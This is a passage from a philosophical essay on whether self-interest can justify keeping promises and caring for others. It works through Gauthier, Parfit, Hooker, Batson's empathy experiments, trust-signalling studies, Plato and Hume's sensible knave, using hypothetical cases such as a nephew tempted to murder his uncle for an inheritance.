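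The nephew might also keep every agreement except when he could gain a fortune without being found out. This resembles Kavka's rule with an exception for platinum opportunities. For decades he would behave exactly as a constrained maximizer does, and perhaps feel as one does too, so his uncle would have almost no evidence of the exception. A defender of Gauthier can reply that a very good judge of character would notice the exception too. But the more skill at judging character the argument requires, the fewer people it applies to.

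### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Suppose people can read one another well enough that it is in the nephew's interest to be a constrained maximizer. On Saturday night he must decide whether to act like one. His uncle has already paid for his education and cannot take it back.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, identifies the principle that Gauthier needs and calls it the Inheritance Principle. If it is rational to have a disposition to choose in a certain way, the choices that come from that disposition are rational too. Gauthier thought this was obvious, since it seems odd to say that a fully rational person would be disposed to act irrationally.

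Parfit rejected Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He pointed out that people who aim to make their own lives go well can ask whether having a disposition would serve that aim, and can ask the same about any act, but the answers may differ. It might be rational to become someone who keeps promises at a loss, and still be irrational to keep those promises.

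In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that you and he share a desert island. You have become someone who always carries out threats, and you have a bomb that could destroy the whole island. By threatening to set it off, you make him your slave. He escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because you then have no reason to threaten him. One day you forget that he has changed, and threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. It was rational for him to become someone who ignores threats, since it freed him. But he knows that you will carry out this threat, and it is hard to believe that it would be rational for him to ignore it and die for a coconut.

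Gauthier came to agree that a useful disposition does not justify every act that comes from it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he proposed that a person should carry out a plan only if they expect to do better that way than if they had never adopted it. By this test, the man should not die over the coconut, since he would have been better off as a slave. The test still supports keeping the promise to the uncle, as long as education followed by years of nursing is better for the nephew than neither.

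Other writers have made Parfit's point with a sillier example that passes this test. An eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it and collect the money, and then your roommate finishes a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. Even with some hair missing, you would be much better off than if you had never pressed the button, so on Gauthier's test you should tear it out. But you already have the money, so tearing out your hair would only hurt you.

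A defender can answer that the eccentric paid you for pressing the button and didn't care what you did later, whereas the uncle paid because he expected his nephew to keep the promise. That difference is real, but it only explains why the uncle paid many years ago. It doesn't give a nephew who cares only about his own future anything to gain by keeping the promise tonight.

Darwall thinks the dispute is about where a theory of rationality should start. Parfit starts with an aim, such as making one's life go well, and judges both people and acts by how well they serve it. Gauthier, at this point in his argument, starts with an ideal of a rational person and asks what that person would do, much as Kant derived right action from an ideal of good character. But Gauthier chooses his ideal person by asking which disposition is most profitable. Darwall objects that this brings back the aim Gauthier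 was trying to get away from, and with it Parfit's argument that the aim should decide which acts are rational.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a disposition to keep agreements consists of. It might be a mechanism, like a strong habit or a hypnotic suggestion, that makes the nephew spare his uncle whatever he wants at the time. His restraint would then be real, but he would hardly be choosing it. Alternatively, the disposition might be a new preference, so that the nephew now cares more about keeping faith with people who keep faith with him than about the money. He then spares his uncle freely and rationally, but he isn't restraining himself, because he is doing what he most wants to do.

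MacIntosh prefers to understand the disposition as a new preference, and argues that treating it as a mechanism would leave Gauthier with another problem. If the nephew adopted the disposition only to win his uncle's trust, the same reasoning gives him grounds to get rid of it once he has that trust. Gauthier can reply that the disposition would never have won any trust if the nephew could drop it at will. MacIntosh answers that this shows only why an inescapable disposition is useful, and that a person who acts on it has "rationally causally configured" himself to behave irrationally.

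### Resolute choice

McClennen defends cooperation without relying on a mechanism. He thinks a rational person can simply adopt the best plan available and keep to it, even if he would have chosen something else when starting afresh at a later stage. He calls this resolute choice.

Suppose that when the nephew was eighteen, an education followed by years of caring for his uncle was worth 3 to him, no education and no duties were worth 1, and an education followed by a broken promise was worth 5. Suppose too that his uncle could see what he was like. If the nephew always reconsidered his plans, both he and his uncle would foresee that he would break the promise. His uncle would keep his money, and the nephew would get 1. A resolute nephew would get 3. Neither could get 5, because the uncle would pay for the education only if he expected the nephew to keep the promise.

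McClennen argues that people who know one another to be rational "owe it to themselves" to cooperate, because cooperating advances their own interests. He thinks a resolute person still acts in line with his own preferences, because a preference for an act can depend on the plan it belongs to. The resolute nephew would rather have the money if he considered the choice in isolation, but he prefers to keep his promise given that his uncle helped him because of it.

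A straightforward maximizer will say that the education is already paid for, so on Saturday night the nephew can break his promise and get 5. McClennen can answer that anyone who reasons this way will keep getting 1 when he could have had 3, which counts against that idea of rationality. This answer works well if the nephew expects more dealings with people who can see how he reasons, but less well if his uncle misjudged him. In that case 5 was available all along, and a nephew who planned from the start to break his promise did best. McClennen's case for resolute choice depends on people being transparent, and the experiments suggest that they are far from it.

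Resolute choice also protects only people with whom the agent has a plan. The nephew promised to look after his uncle, but he promised nothing to the man next door. Gauthier extends the argument by asking what rules people would have agreed to if they had bargained from a fair starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism reports the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Gauthier replied that he was using the imagined bargain only to discover what practical rationality requires. But the advantage of being resolute came from a real exchange, in which the uncle paid because of what he expected his nephew to do. Somebody who breaks the terms of an imagined bargain has not taken anything that another person gave him on those terms.

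### Gauthier's later view

By 1993, according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had abandoned several main points of *Morals by Agreement*. He also came to think that he should have started from an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, rather than from the prisoner's dilemma. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that authorities on game theory had also questioned whether the dilemma was the right tool for moral theory. But an assurance game doesn't fit the nephew's case, because he is tempted to cheat someone who cooperates.

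Twenty years later Gauthier went further and rejected the idea that rational people maximize. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. When the two households attack each other, they get 1 each, which is not Pareto-optimal because both would do better with peace. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), Gauthier argues that rational people cooperate to bring about a Pareto-optimal outcome they have agreed on, instead of looking for their best reply to what others do. In a review of Gauthier's collected essays, *Rational Deliberation* (2022), Hurley quotes his complaint about the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". Gauthier found it implausible that people could interact fully rationally and still miss benefits that some of them could have had without making others worse off.

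Pareto-optimality doesn't by itself rule out cheating. If A attacks while B keeps the peace, A gets 5 and B gets 0, and every outcome in the table that is better for B is worse for A. So Gauthier needs a further principle, which he calls maximin proportionate gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one first works out how much each party could gain if it got all the benefits of cooperation. One then looks at what fraction of that gain each party receives under each outcome, and chooses the outcome where the smallest fraction is as large as possible.

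Each household gets 1 without cooperation. If the households can settle matters by lottery, A can get at most 4⅓ while leaving B with at least 1. That lottery has a one-third chance of peace and a two-thirds chance that A attacks while B does not. A's largest possible gain is therefore 3⅓, and B's is the same. Peace gives each household a gain of 2, which is 60 percent of its largest possible gain. Any other arrangement gives at least one of them less than 60 percent, so the principle selects peace.

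On this view, the nephew would be irrational to kill his uncle even if he knew that the killing would benefit him. A straightforward maximizer would agree that he and his uncle both do better by cooperating than by cheating each other, but would object that he does better still if he alone cheats. Gauthier can reply that the uncle could reason in the same way, and that two people who do so will both be worse off. That is true, but the nephew knows that his uncle is not going to cheat.

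Critics think that Gauthier can derive morality from rationality only because his account of rationality already includes it. Uzan-Milofsky found that in his earlier work, the notion of a fully rational person already contained the impartiality he was trying to derive. The Stanford entry reports a similar criticism by Michael Moehler, who says that constrained maximization gives practical reasoning moral content and so abandons the traditional contractarian project. The objection is even harder to avoid when a rational person is defined as someone who gives up a gain for himself to reach a fair outcome for both parties.

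Gauthier seems to have accepted some of this. Hurley reports that in the later essays benefit is only one of several sources of reasons. A person who acts only for his own benefit can't be a true friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. Gauthier thought the same about morality. A person gets the benefits of a moral life only by treating the fact that he made a promise as a reason to keep it. People can consider benefit when they judge whether a practice such as promising is worth having, but benefit does not determine how much weight a promise has on a particular occasion.

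In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), Gauthier argues that the best justification for a social practice is that people would have agreed to it in advance. The members of the society he describes have no common goal and use the society to pursue their own good, so self-interest still helps justify its rules. But he no longer accepts premise 1 of the fragility argument, that a person has reason to keep a constraint only because keeping it benefits him. If the nephew reasons as Gauthier finally recommended, he has a reason, independent of his own benefit, to keep his promise.

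### How constrained maximizers could get started

Hampton's dilemma is that whatever stops people from cooperating before they make an agreement will also stop them from keeping it. This applies to Gauthier as well as to Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier answers that people who see that they would do better as constrained maximizers can retrain themselves not to think first of their own interests when dealing with like-minded people.

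The translucency condition makes it hard to see how this could begin. As the share of constrained maximizers approaches zero, the required value of *p*/*q* grows without limit. Suppose that constrained maximizers recognize each other 90 percent of the time and fall for a cheat 20 percent of the time, so that *p*/*q* is 4.5. With the payoffs in the first column of the table, it is then in a person's interest to be a constrained maximizer only if more than about 29 percent of people already are. In a population of straightforward maximizers, everyone who changes before that point is reached loses by it, so none of them has a selfish reason to change.

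Gauthier could reply that a handful of constrained maximizers may be enough if they deal mostly with one another, as members of a family or small sect might. This is plausible as history, but families and sects don't usually start with people who are indifferent to one another. Their members trust one another because of affection, upbringing or a shared faith.

Hampton argued that people who valued dealing with others only for what they got out of it probably could not make themselves keep their agreements without some natural inclination to morality. She did agree with Gauthier that moral rules should appeal to each person's interests, so that nobody has to accept exploitation or unlimited self-sacrifice. In the last chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier describes a "liberal individual" whose feelings have changed through living by fair rules. Hampton's objection is that people would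 need some of those feelings before they could begin to live by the rules.

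## Coming to care about others for their own sake

Hampton doubted that people who dealt with others only for gain could make themselves keep their agreements. A nephew who loved his uncle would not have this difficulty. He would measure out the right dose even if he noticed that the doctor was careless and the estate was large. Some philosophers have argued that a sensibly self-interested person will try to become more like this nephew, because people who care only about their own good tend to have worse lives.

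### The paradox of egoism

The English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), argued that people cannot enjoy anything unless they want something besides their own happiness. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing stones only because they have an appetite for food, so someone who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to enjoy. Butler counted love of one's neighbor among the desires that make enjoyment possible, and concluded that it is no more opposed to self-love than ambition is.

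This doesn't show that anyone needs to care about other people, since someone could get enjoyment from chess or, as Butler admitted, revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism adds that a person may enjoy helping others only because it makes them feel powerful.

Butler also thought that people could spoil their own enjoyment by keeping "so steady and fixed an eye" on their interests that they missed pleasures open to everybody else. He compared this to being too fond of a child, which usually does the child no good. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called it the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism": a person who aims at the greatest pleasure for himself will get more of it if he partly loses sight of that aim. Sidgwick thought a sensible egoist would therefore limit how often he thought about his own pleasure, but he did not think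 the paradox refuted egoism.

Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, describes a metallurgy student called Catherine who loves going to lectures on history, art and psychology and would be bored without these interests. Sometimes she goes to so many that she makes herself ill, and the last few are not worth it. Hooker argues that if her interests were weak enough to give way to prudence every time, they would also be too weak to give her much pleasure. Catherine therefore does best with desires that sometimes lead her to act against her own good.

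The argument assumes that Catherine can't switch off her interest in art whenever it becomes harmful. Hooker thinks most people can't do this with most desires. Anyone able to do so would have the pleasure without the illness, and would have no selfish reason to let a desire overpower his prudence.

This applies most obviously to friendship. Hooker points out that most people need affection and are more likely to get it from people they care about. But this gives a person no reason to care about anyone whose affection he doesn't need, and some of the worst villains have loved their families. Sidgwick thought that most people would be happier with more sympathy, but he also saw that strong sympathy for a few people can make someone treat everyone else worse. A nephew who loved his daughter but not his uncle might want the inheritance for her, and would then have an extra reason to kill his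 uncle.

### Self-effacing theories

In the first part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them will achieve those aims less well. His example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and depressed. If she cared less about her books, she would be less tired, but she would find her work boring and be worse off overall.

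According to rational egoism, Kate acts irrationally when she works herself into a depression, but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that makes her do it. Parfit saw no contradiction in this because he judged whether it is rational to have a desire separately from whether it is rational to act on it, as he did with the man who ignored threats.

A theory is self-effacing if people who accept it have reason to make themselves believe another theory. Suppose others could always tell what you thought about promises, and would deal with you only if you believed it rational to keep promises even when you lose by it. An egoist would then have a selfish reason to stop believing in egoism. Hooker reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that people can read minds. He argues that most people do better if they want to do the kinds of things their society's moral rules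 require, since they will usually have to do them anyway and may as well enjoy it. Someone who had these desires and also believed in egoism would feel some tension between them, and so would be better off believing something else.

Parfit denied that this would make egoism false. If a tyrant tortured everyone who believed that the earth goes round the sun, we would all have reason to believe otherwise, but it would still be true. However, the same point applies to whatever the egoist comes to believe instead. He is better off believing that he should keep his promises for other people's sake, but that is no evidence that the belief is true.

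### How a selfish person could change

Nobody can simply decide to love his uncle, as he can decide to visit him. Sidgwick thought this mattered less than it seems, because people usually become interested in whatever they put effort into. People who take up a game for amusement, for example, soon want to win it. He added that nobody starts with only selfish desires, so a person who wants to become more sympathetic can put himself in situations that bring out feelings he already has.

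In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested how such feelings could be useful. He imagines that Smith wants to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones always acts in his own interest, Smith can take the briefcase safely. If Smith knows that Jones flies into a rage when anyone steals from him, Smith will probably leave it alone, and Jones will keep his briefcase and his earnings. Frank thought that guilt and love work in much the same way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a better business partner, and someone who married for love is less likely to leave when a richer suitor appears.

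This benefits the person who has the emotion only if others can see that he has it. Frank believed that faces and voices reveal it. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson and colleagues point out that if such signs are merely hard to fake, cheats who became good at faking them would do very well.

Gauthier's "liberal individual" changes more slowly. Gauthier contrasts her with "economic man", who follows fair rules to get other people's cooperation and would gladly be free of them. The liberal individual may accept the rules for the same reason at first. But as she finds that others treat her fairly, she comes to enjoy working with them for its own sake, and then to value the people themselves.

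Gauthier wanted the rules to benefit everyone before anyone became fond of anyone else, because affection makes people easy to exploit. A wife who loves her husband, for example, may accept an arrangement that benefits only him. Gauthier's liberal individual can look back at how her feelings developed and see that nobody took advantage of her. But she still needs a reason to go on valuing a colleague who can no longer contribute.

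### Batson's experiments

None of these changes could happen if psychological egoism were true. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy want to help the other person or want something for themselves.

In a 1981 experiment, Batson had 44 women watch a student called Elaine, who was pretending to get electric shocks, and then gave them the chance to take her place. They thought the shocks were real. Some believed they could leave after watching two of her ten trials, while others believed they would have to watch them all. Batson also led half of the women to think that Elaine shared their interests and values, which he expected to increase their empathy.

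Among volunteers who thought that Elaine was unlike them, 64 percent offered to take her place when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 percent did so when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 percent offered when they would otherwise have to keep watching, and 91 percent when they could leave. Each of the four groups had only 11 women, so these figures are rough. But if empathy had merely made volunteers want to stop feeling upset, many more of those who thought Elaine was like them should have left when they could.

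Batson tested other selfish explanations in later experiments, which the Stanford entry summarizes.

| Why people who feel empathy might help | What Batson changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To end their own distress | He gave them an easier way to end it | They helped as often |
| To avoid other people's disapproval | He let them believe that nobody would know | They helped as often |
| To feel pleased with themselves | He varied whether they were the ones who could help | Their mood depended on whether the person still needed help |
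| To avoid guilt | He let them believe that few others had volunteered | They helped as often |

An egoist can suggest that the volunteers expected to go on feeling upset after they left the room. A later experiment tested this, and its results supported Batson. Some other selfish motive may still explain all the results, but nobody has yet found a convincing one.

Batson's volunteers wanted to help a stranger for a few minutes, at a moderate sacrifice to themselves. The experiments are good evidence that unselfish concern is possible, but little evidence of whether a selfish person could develop it on purpose, or whether it would last once it required a great sacrifice.

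The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that unselfish concern leads parents to care for their children more reliably than self-interest does. A selfish parent helps a crying child only if the crying upsets the parent and the parent believes that helping is the best way to feel better. Either condition can fail, and a parent who simply wants the child to be well doesn't depend on either. Critics reasonably reply that weak unselfish concern might produce less care than a strong selfish motive.

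### Whether pretending would be enough

The Stanford entry's objection to egoists applies here too, since convincingly pretending to care will often satisfy people. Hooker replies that it is very hard to fake affection indefinitely, and that friends who find out usually stop caring in return.

A false friend can also find that the pretense isn't worth the effort. According to *Cooperating to show that you care*, a signal stays honest if sending it leaves sincere people better off overall but not insincere ones. Someone who enjoys a sick friend's company can easily visit him every day for a year, but someone who only hopes for a favor will probably give up.

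A false friend may also give himself away by working out what he stands to gain. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) developed a theory of why people trust those who don't calculate, and applied it to friendship, love and principle. We can adapt their idea to the two households. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, and attacking a peaceful neighbor usually yields 5 but yields 50 in one round out of twenty. Household A can check the prize before it decides whether to attack. Household B keeps the peace until it sees A attack or check the prize, and attacks in every round after that.

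If A never checks and always keeps the peace, it can expect a total of 30. If it checks openly and attacks, it can expect only about 16. But if it can check without B noticing, and attacks only when the prize is 50, it can expect 40. So A benefits from not checking only if B would notice.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments to test whether people cooperate without calculating the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one, they recorded whether people chose to see the exact cost of cooperating before deciding, and in the other, how long people spent considering it. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so were also more trustworthy than people who calculated first, and others trusted them more.

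Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the test with 1,306 pairs of British volunteers. The first member of each pair could help a victim at a cost of up to 10 pence, and could check the exact cost before deciding. The second member then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first member chose what share to give back. The share of first members who checked the cost was 78 percent when the second member could not see whether they had checked, and 69 percent when the second member could.

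| | Checked the cost | Did not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpers: share of partner's money they received** | 61% | 63% |
| **Helpers: share they gave back** | 44% | 49% |
| **Non-helpers: share of partner's money they received** | 30% | 29% |
| **Non-helpers: share they gave back** | 21% | 16% |

Someone who sent a pound to a helper would get back about £1.46 if the helper hadn't checked the cost and £1.31 if he had, so people who didn't calculate were more trustworthy. But their partners hardly rewarded them for it. The small difference in what the two kinds of helper received could easily have been chance, although it was larger among volunteers who had understood the instructions well. Whether people helped at all had a much larger effect on what they received. The drop from 78 to 69 percent also suggests that some people avoid calculating only when somebody is watching, which is a kind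 of pretense.

Other evidence on pretending is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, 32 percent of people were generous when they knew a later partner might learn of it, compared with 20 percent when they did not. The difference was only weakly significant, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the extra generosity made it harder to tell whom to trust.

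Even when observers do reward sincerity, they may not be rewarding concern for other people. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people contribute to a common project to show that they will repay trust later. The model's results hold even if the project benefits nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. A gang member can prove his devotion to the gang by making great sacrifices for it, without making his victims any safer.

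The best reply to the objection may be that someone who successfully pretends to care about others still has no friends. If friendship is part of what makes his life go well, and friends have to care about each other, then he is missing something that pretending can't give him. That is a good reason to care about a few people, but most of his dealings are with people whose friendship he doesn't need.

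### When a large sacrifice falls due

A person who really cares about others may one day have to give up more than he gained by caring. Suppose that sincere concern for his friends is worth 10 a year to him, that a convincing pretense would be worth 8, and that there is a 5 percent chance over forty years that one of them will need him to sacrifice 1,000. Over the forty years, caring is then worth 350 on average and pretending 320, so it is in his interest to care. If the chance of such a sacrifice is 10 percent, caring is worth only 300 and he would do better to pretend. Either way, on the day his friend needs him, he would be 1,000 better off if he refused.

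The best plan for him would be to care sincerely for forty years and stop on that day. Sidgwick thought that anyone who still believed in egoism could do roughly this. Such a person can form habits of virtue, perhaps strong ones, but when virtue demands an extreme sacrifice he "must always be able to deliberate afresh". He will notice a sacrifice that large, however little he usually thinks about his interests.

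Sidgwick considered someone who changes his mind completely and comes to put duty before interest. He may go through with the sacrifice, and the joy of wholehearted devotion might make his life happier on the whole. Sidgwick was prepared to believe this of people with unusually refined moral feelings, but he thought most people get far more pleasure from other things, such as power, science or the people they love. Hooker agrees that most people do best with moral desires strong enough to make decent behavior pleasant, but not so strong that they always override other desires. An uncle would want his nephew's moral desires to be stronger than that.

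### A friendship begun for advantage

If a person remembers that he came to care about someone because it was useful, he may wonder whether to go on caring when it stops being useful. Hooker imagines a prisoner serving a life sentence with two cellmates he cares nothing about. He asks the prison psychologists to make him fond of them so that his life will be more pleasant. Twenty years later he has a chance to escape, but only by doing them great harm, and he finds that he still cares what happens to them. Hooker says his concern now has "a life of its own". It continues even though it no longer benefits him, whereas someone who wants an operation only for his health stops wanting it when he learns that it won't help.

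This shows that the concern is unselfish, whatever its origin, but not that the prisoner will think it worth keeping. Hooker notes that people can take steps to get rid of desires they have cultivated.

Suppose Ruth, a young architect, joins a walking club because one of its members, Martin, chooses architects for a large housing company. He gives her some work, and over ten years they become close friends. Then Martin has a stroke. He loses his job, speaks with difficulty and will probably live for another two years. Ruth visits him every Thursday and comes home tired and sad. If each visit leaves her worse off by 1, and the guilt of stopping would leave her worse off by 30 in all, then over a hundred weeks she would be better off by 70 if she stopped.

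Ruth remembers why she joined the club, but this need not change her reasons for visiting Martin. If someone asks, she can say that he is lonely and likes to hear about her buildings, which would be just as true if they had met by accident.

Now suppose Ruth accepts self-interest grounding, so she thinks the friendship was only ever worth having for what it did for her. She still feels sorry for Martin, and may go on visiting him for months. Sidgwick observed that people who change their moral views usually keep some of the likings and aversions they grew up with, even though they no longer think them justified. But Ruth has reason to treat her affection as she would a craving for cigarettes, and to wean herself off it by visiting every other week, then once a month.

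Imagine that a doctor offers Ruth a pill that would painlessly remove both her affection and her guilt. If she believes that only her own good gives her reasons, she should take it, because it would leave her better off by 100. If Martin's loneliness matters to her in itself, the pill is a bad idea, because she would stop visiting him and he would still be lonely. On the instrumental theory, wanting Martin to have company is reason enough to refuse the pill, without any special theory of morality.

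Ruth's concern for Martin is stable under reflection if she can understand exactly how and why she acquired it and still see good reason to keep it. She can do this if she thinks Martin's loneliness gives her a reason to visit, whatever the visits do for her. But she then rejects premise 1 of the fragility argument, that she has reason to keep a commitment only because keeping it benefits her. Self-interest caused her to become Martin's friend, and perhaps gave her a good reason to, but it doesn't justify her visits now. If she still accepts premise 1, her friendship rests on self-interest, but it will end if she thinks clearly about it once Martin has nothing to give her.

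A defender could say, as Gauthier came to say about promises, that Ruth can judge the friendship by its benefits and still decide what to do each Thursday by thinking about Martin. This works as long as she never asks whether the friendship is still worth having, but a stroke is likely to raise that question. If she answers it by looking at what she gets from Martin, she will stop visiting. She may keep visiting because of what he needs, but then she is no longer judging the friendship by its benefits to her.

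Ruth might also have forgotten why she joined the walking club, or never have thought about what justifies a friendship. Many loyal friends are like this, and they may be entirely reliable. Martin would have nothing to worry about unless somebody persuaded her that only her own good could give her a reason to visit.

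## Whether being moral is part of one's own good

The earlier arithmetic, by which Ruth would be better off if she stopped visiting Martin, counted only how tired, sad and guilty she felt. Many philosophers would say that it left something out. If being a loyal friend is itself part of living well, Ruth loses something by abandoning Martin, even if a pill takes away her guilt. Similarly, the nephew might lose something by killing his uncle even if nobody found out and he never felt remorse. If that loss is always greater than the gain, premise 2 of the fragility argument is false, because breaking a constraint never benefits the person who breaks it.

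### Feeling worse and being worse off

People who say that a murderer harms himself may be making a causal claim, that murder leads to misery through guilt, fear or loneliness. Or they may be making a constitutive claim, that being a murderer is itself a bad way to live, whatever it leads to. Similarly, most people think that a man whose friends all secretly despise him has a worse life than he believes, even if he never finds out and feels perfectly happy.

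A murderer who died old and cheerful would be a counterexample to the causal claim, if its defenders think it holds for everybody, but not to the constitutive claim, whose defenders don't think that a murderer has to notice what he has lost. To challenge the constitutive claim, a critic has to describe a wicked life and a decent one that are otherwise alike, and persuade us that the wicked one is no worse for the person who lives it. Almost everyone agrees that the murderer's life is morally worse, but it doesn't follow that it is worse for him.

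### Plato's answer to Glaucon

Glaucon had asked Socrates to show that a just man is better off than the shepherd with the ring. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates begins his answer with the soul. A thirsty man sometimes wants to drink but refuses to. Socrates argues that one thing can't pull in opposite directions at once, so the soul must have parts. Reason considers what is good for the whole person, appetite wants food, drink, sex and money, and spirit feels anger and pride. Socrates tells the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses at the place of execution and longed to look at them, though the longing disgusted him. He finally ran up to them, cursing his own eyes. His appetite had overcome his reason, even though his spirit sided with reason.

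A person is just when reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite obeys. Socrates describes injustice as a civil war among these parts of the soul and compares it to disease. If life is not worth living with a ruined body, however much food, drink and power one has, it can hardly be worth living with a ruined soul. The comparison combines both kinds of claim, that unjust acts cause disorder in the soul, as bad habits cause illness, and that this disorder is bad for the person whether or not it hurts.

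Later, Socrates imagines a many-headed beast, a lion and a man joined inside a human skin. Anyone who thinks injustice is profitable, he says, must think it is profitable to feed the beast and starve the man. He asks whether a father would profit by selling his son or daughter to cruel and evil masters, however much gold he got. If not, it is odd to think that someone profits by enslaving the best part of himself to the worst for gold. Socrates adds that punishment can tame the beast, while a wrongdoer who escapes punishment becomes even worse. On this view, the nephew is wrong to count the small risk of being caught as a reason for the murder.

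Plato also argues that the just life is more pleasant. Socrates calculates, at least partly as a joke, that a good king lives 729 times as pleasantly as a tyrant, a figure close to the number of days and nights in a year. He would not accept a tyrant's claim to enjoy his life as a counterexample, because he has already said that people who have never known real pleasure mistake relief from pain for it, as someone who had never seen white might think that grey was the opposite of black.

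The weakest step in the argument is from an orderly soul to decent conduct. Socrates asks whether a man with a well-ordered soul would steal gold left with him for safekeeping. Glaucon says that he wouldn't, and they move on. But suppose that the nephew is temperate and even-tempered, has no taste for luxury, and wants the inheritance so that he can give up his job and spend his life on mathematics. He could still, calmly and after long thought, measure out the overdose.

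It is hard to say that appetite has overthrown the nephew's reason. Plato could answer that someone who truly loved learning would want too little from the world to commit murder, which is probably true of most mathematicians. Or he could answer that reason cannot be ruling a man who commits murder. But then the nephew's soul is disordered by definition, and Plato has no separate evidence that the disorder is bad for the nephew.

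### Virtue as part or all of a good life

Aristotle and the Stoics started from the idea of a final end, which the Greeks called *eudaimonia*. Translators usually render it as "happiness" or "flourishing", but it means living one's whole life well rather than having a feeling. Annas (2008), in *Virtue Ethics and the Charge of Egoism*, explains that people arrive at the idea by being asked why they are doing something, and then why they want that, until their answers lead to some broad conception of how their lives should go.

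Bloomfield (2008) explains in *Morality and Self-Interest* that Aristotle thought a happy life requires virtue along with other goods, while the Stoics thought virtue is enough by itself. The Stoic view implies that a good man could be happy while being tortured on the rack, which Aristotle thought was nonsense.

A Stoic would tell the nephew that the inheritance adds nothing to his good, so he would be giving up virtue for something that doesn't matter. An Aristotelian would agree with him that money is worth having but say that no amount of it can give an unjust man a good life. So a good man has a strong reason to stay good, but a man who is already bad has less reason to act justly, since he has no good life to lose. To give him a strong reason, an Aristotelian needs something like Plato's claim that every undetected wrong leaves the wrongdoer worse off than before.

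Aristotle's position is also harder to accept when the gain is something better than money. Bloomfield gives the example of a parent whose child will die without a transplant and who could buy the organ on the black market, perhaps one taken from a prisoner in a distant country. A parent who refuses may be doing the right thing. But if the child dies, few people except Stoics would say that the parent is better off for having refused.

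### Hume's reply to the knave

Although Hume doubted that he could convince the knave, he explained why honest people needn't envy him. They have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also often see knaves ruin themselves. A man who plans to cheat only a little eventually meets a temptation he can't resist, and nobody trusts him again. Even a knave who is never caught gives up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume thought the best pleasures, such as conversation, study, health and the beauty of nature, cost little or nothing.

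The warning about temptation adds to the argument that exceptions are hard to recognize, since a knave may misjudge his own self-control as well as the risk. But as Pigden remarks, the failures of overconfident knaves don't show that cautious ones will fail. The point about simple pleasures is a good reason not to steal to buy a carriage. However, a knave can enjoy conversation and country walks as much as anybody, and he may steal to have more time for them.

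The remaining benefit is peace of mind. Pigden points out that Hume promises it only to people with "ingenuous", or honest, natures who feel its importance. He thinks Hume comes close to the tautology that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) similarly argues that anyone who already has a conscience has reason not to offend it, but the knave is asking whether to have one.

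The same article argues that Hume's reply fails and that he knew it. On this reading, Hume claims only that an honest person of modest means enjoys more pleasure overall than a knave, not that knaves are unhappy. But he also believed that what makes people happy depends on their temperament, so some people may be happier as knaves. According to the article, Hume gave the argument anyway because it is generally true and benefits society. Hume's text offers some support for this. Shortly before introducing the knave, he writes that people will detest a theory that leads to harmful conduct, even if they can't refute it, and asks why anyone should "dig up the pestilence from the pit".

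The philosopher Annette Baier thought Hume's reply was exactly what it should be. She argued that, on Hume's view, a person's true interest depends on what that person values, and no neutral standpoint exists from which to choose between the knave's idea of his interest and the honest man's. If she is right, honest people have good reason to stay honest, but the knave may have equally good reason to remain a knave.

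Some of Hume's early critics thought that this result discredited his whole system. In the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, George Gleig imagined a knave who secretly robs a miser, makes himself comfortable for life and gives some of the money to the poor. Gleig thought that religion could offer this man an adequate motive for honesty but Hume could not. The clergyman William Paley also concluded that morality needed "additional sanctions". Pigden replies that such arguments either assume that knavery is irrational, which is what they have to prove, or show only that it would be bad if knavery were rational.

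### The contented wrongdoer

Pigden thinks Jane Austen understood better than Hume how vice might benefit a person, since Hume had allowed this only for injustice. Mr Elliot, in *Persuasion*, breaks no laws. When he is young and poor, he lives off his friend Charles Smith and marries a woman he despises for her money. He encourages the Smiths to spend more than they can afford, and they are ruined. After Smith dies, he won't bother to recover some property for the widow, who is now poor and ill. Later he courts his cousin Anne, but loses her and consoles himself with a mistress. He is still rich, he will probably inherit a title, and few people know what he has done. Pigden says that although we might not want to be Mr Elliot because of his impoverished emotions, he might not want to have our scruples.

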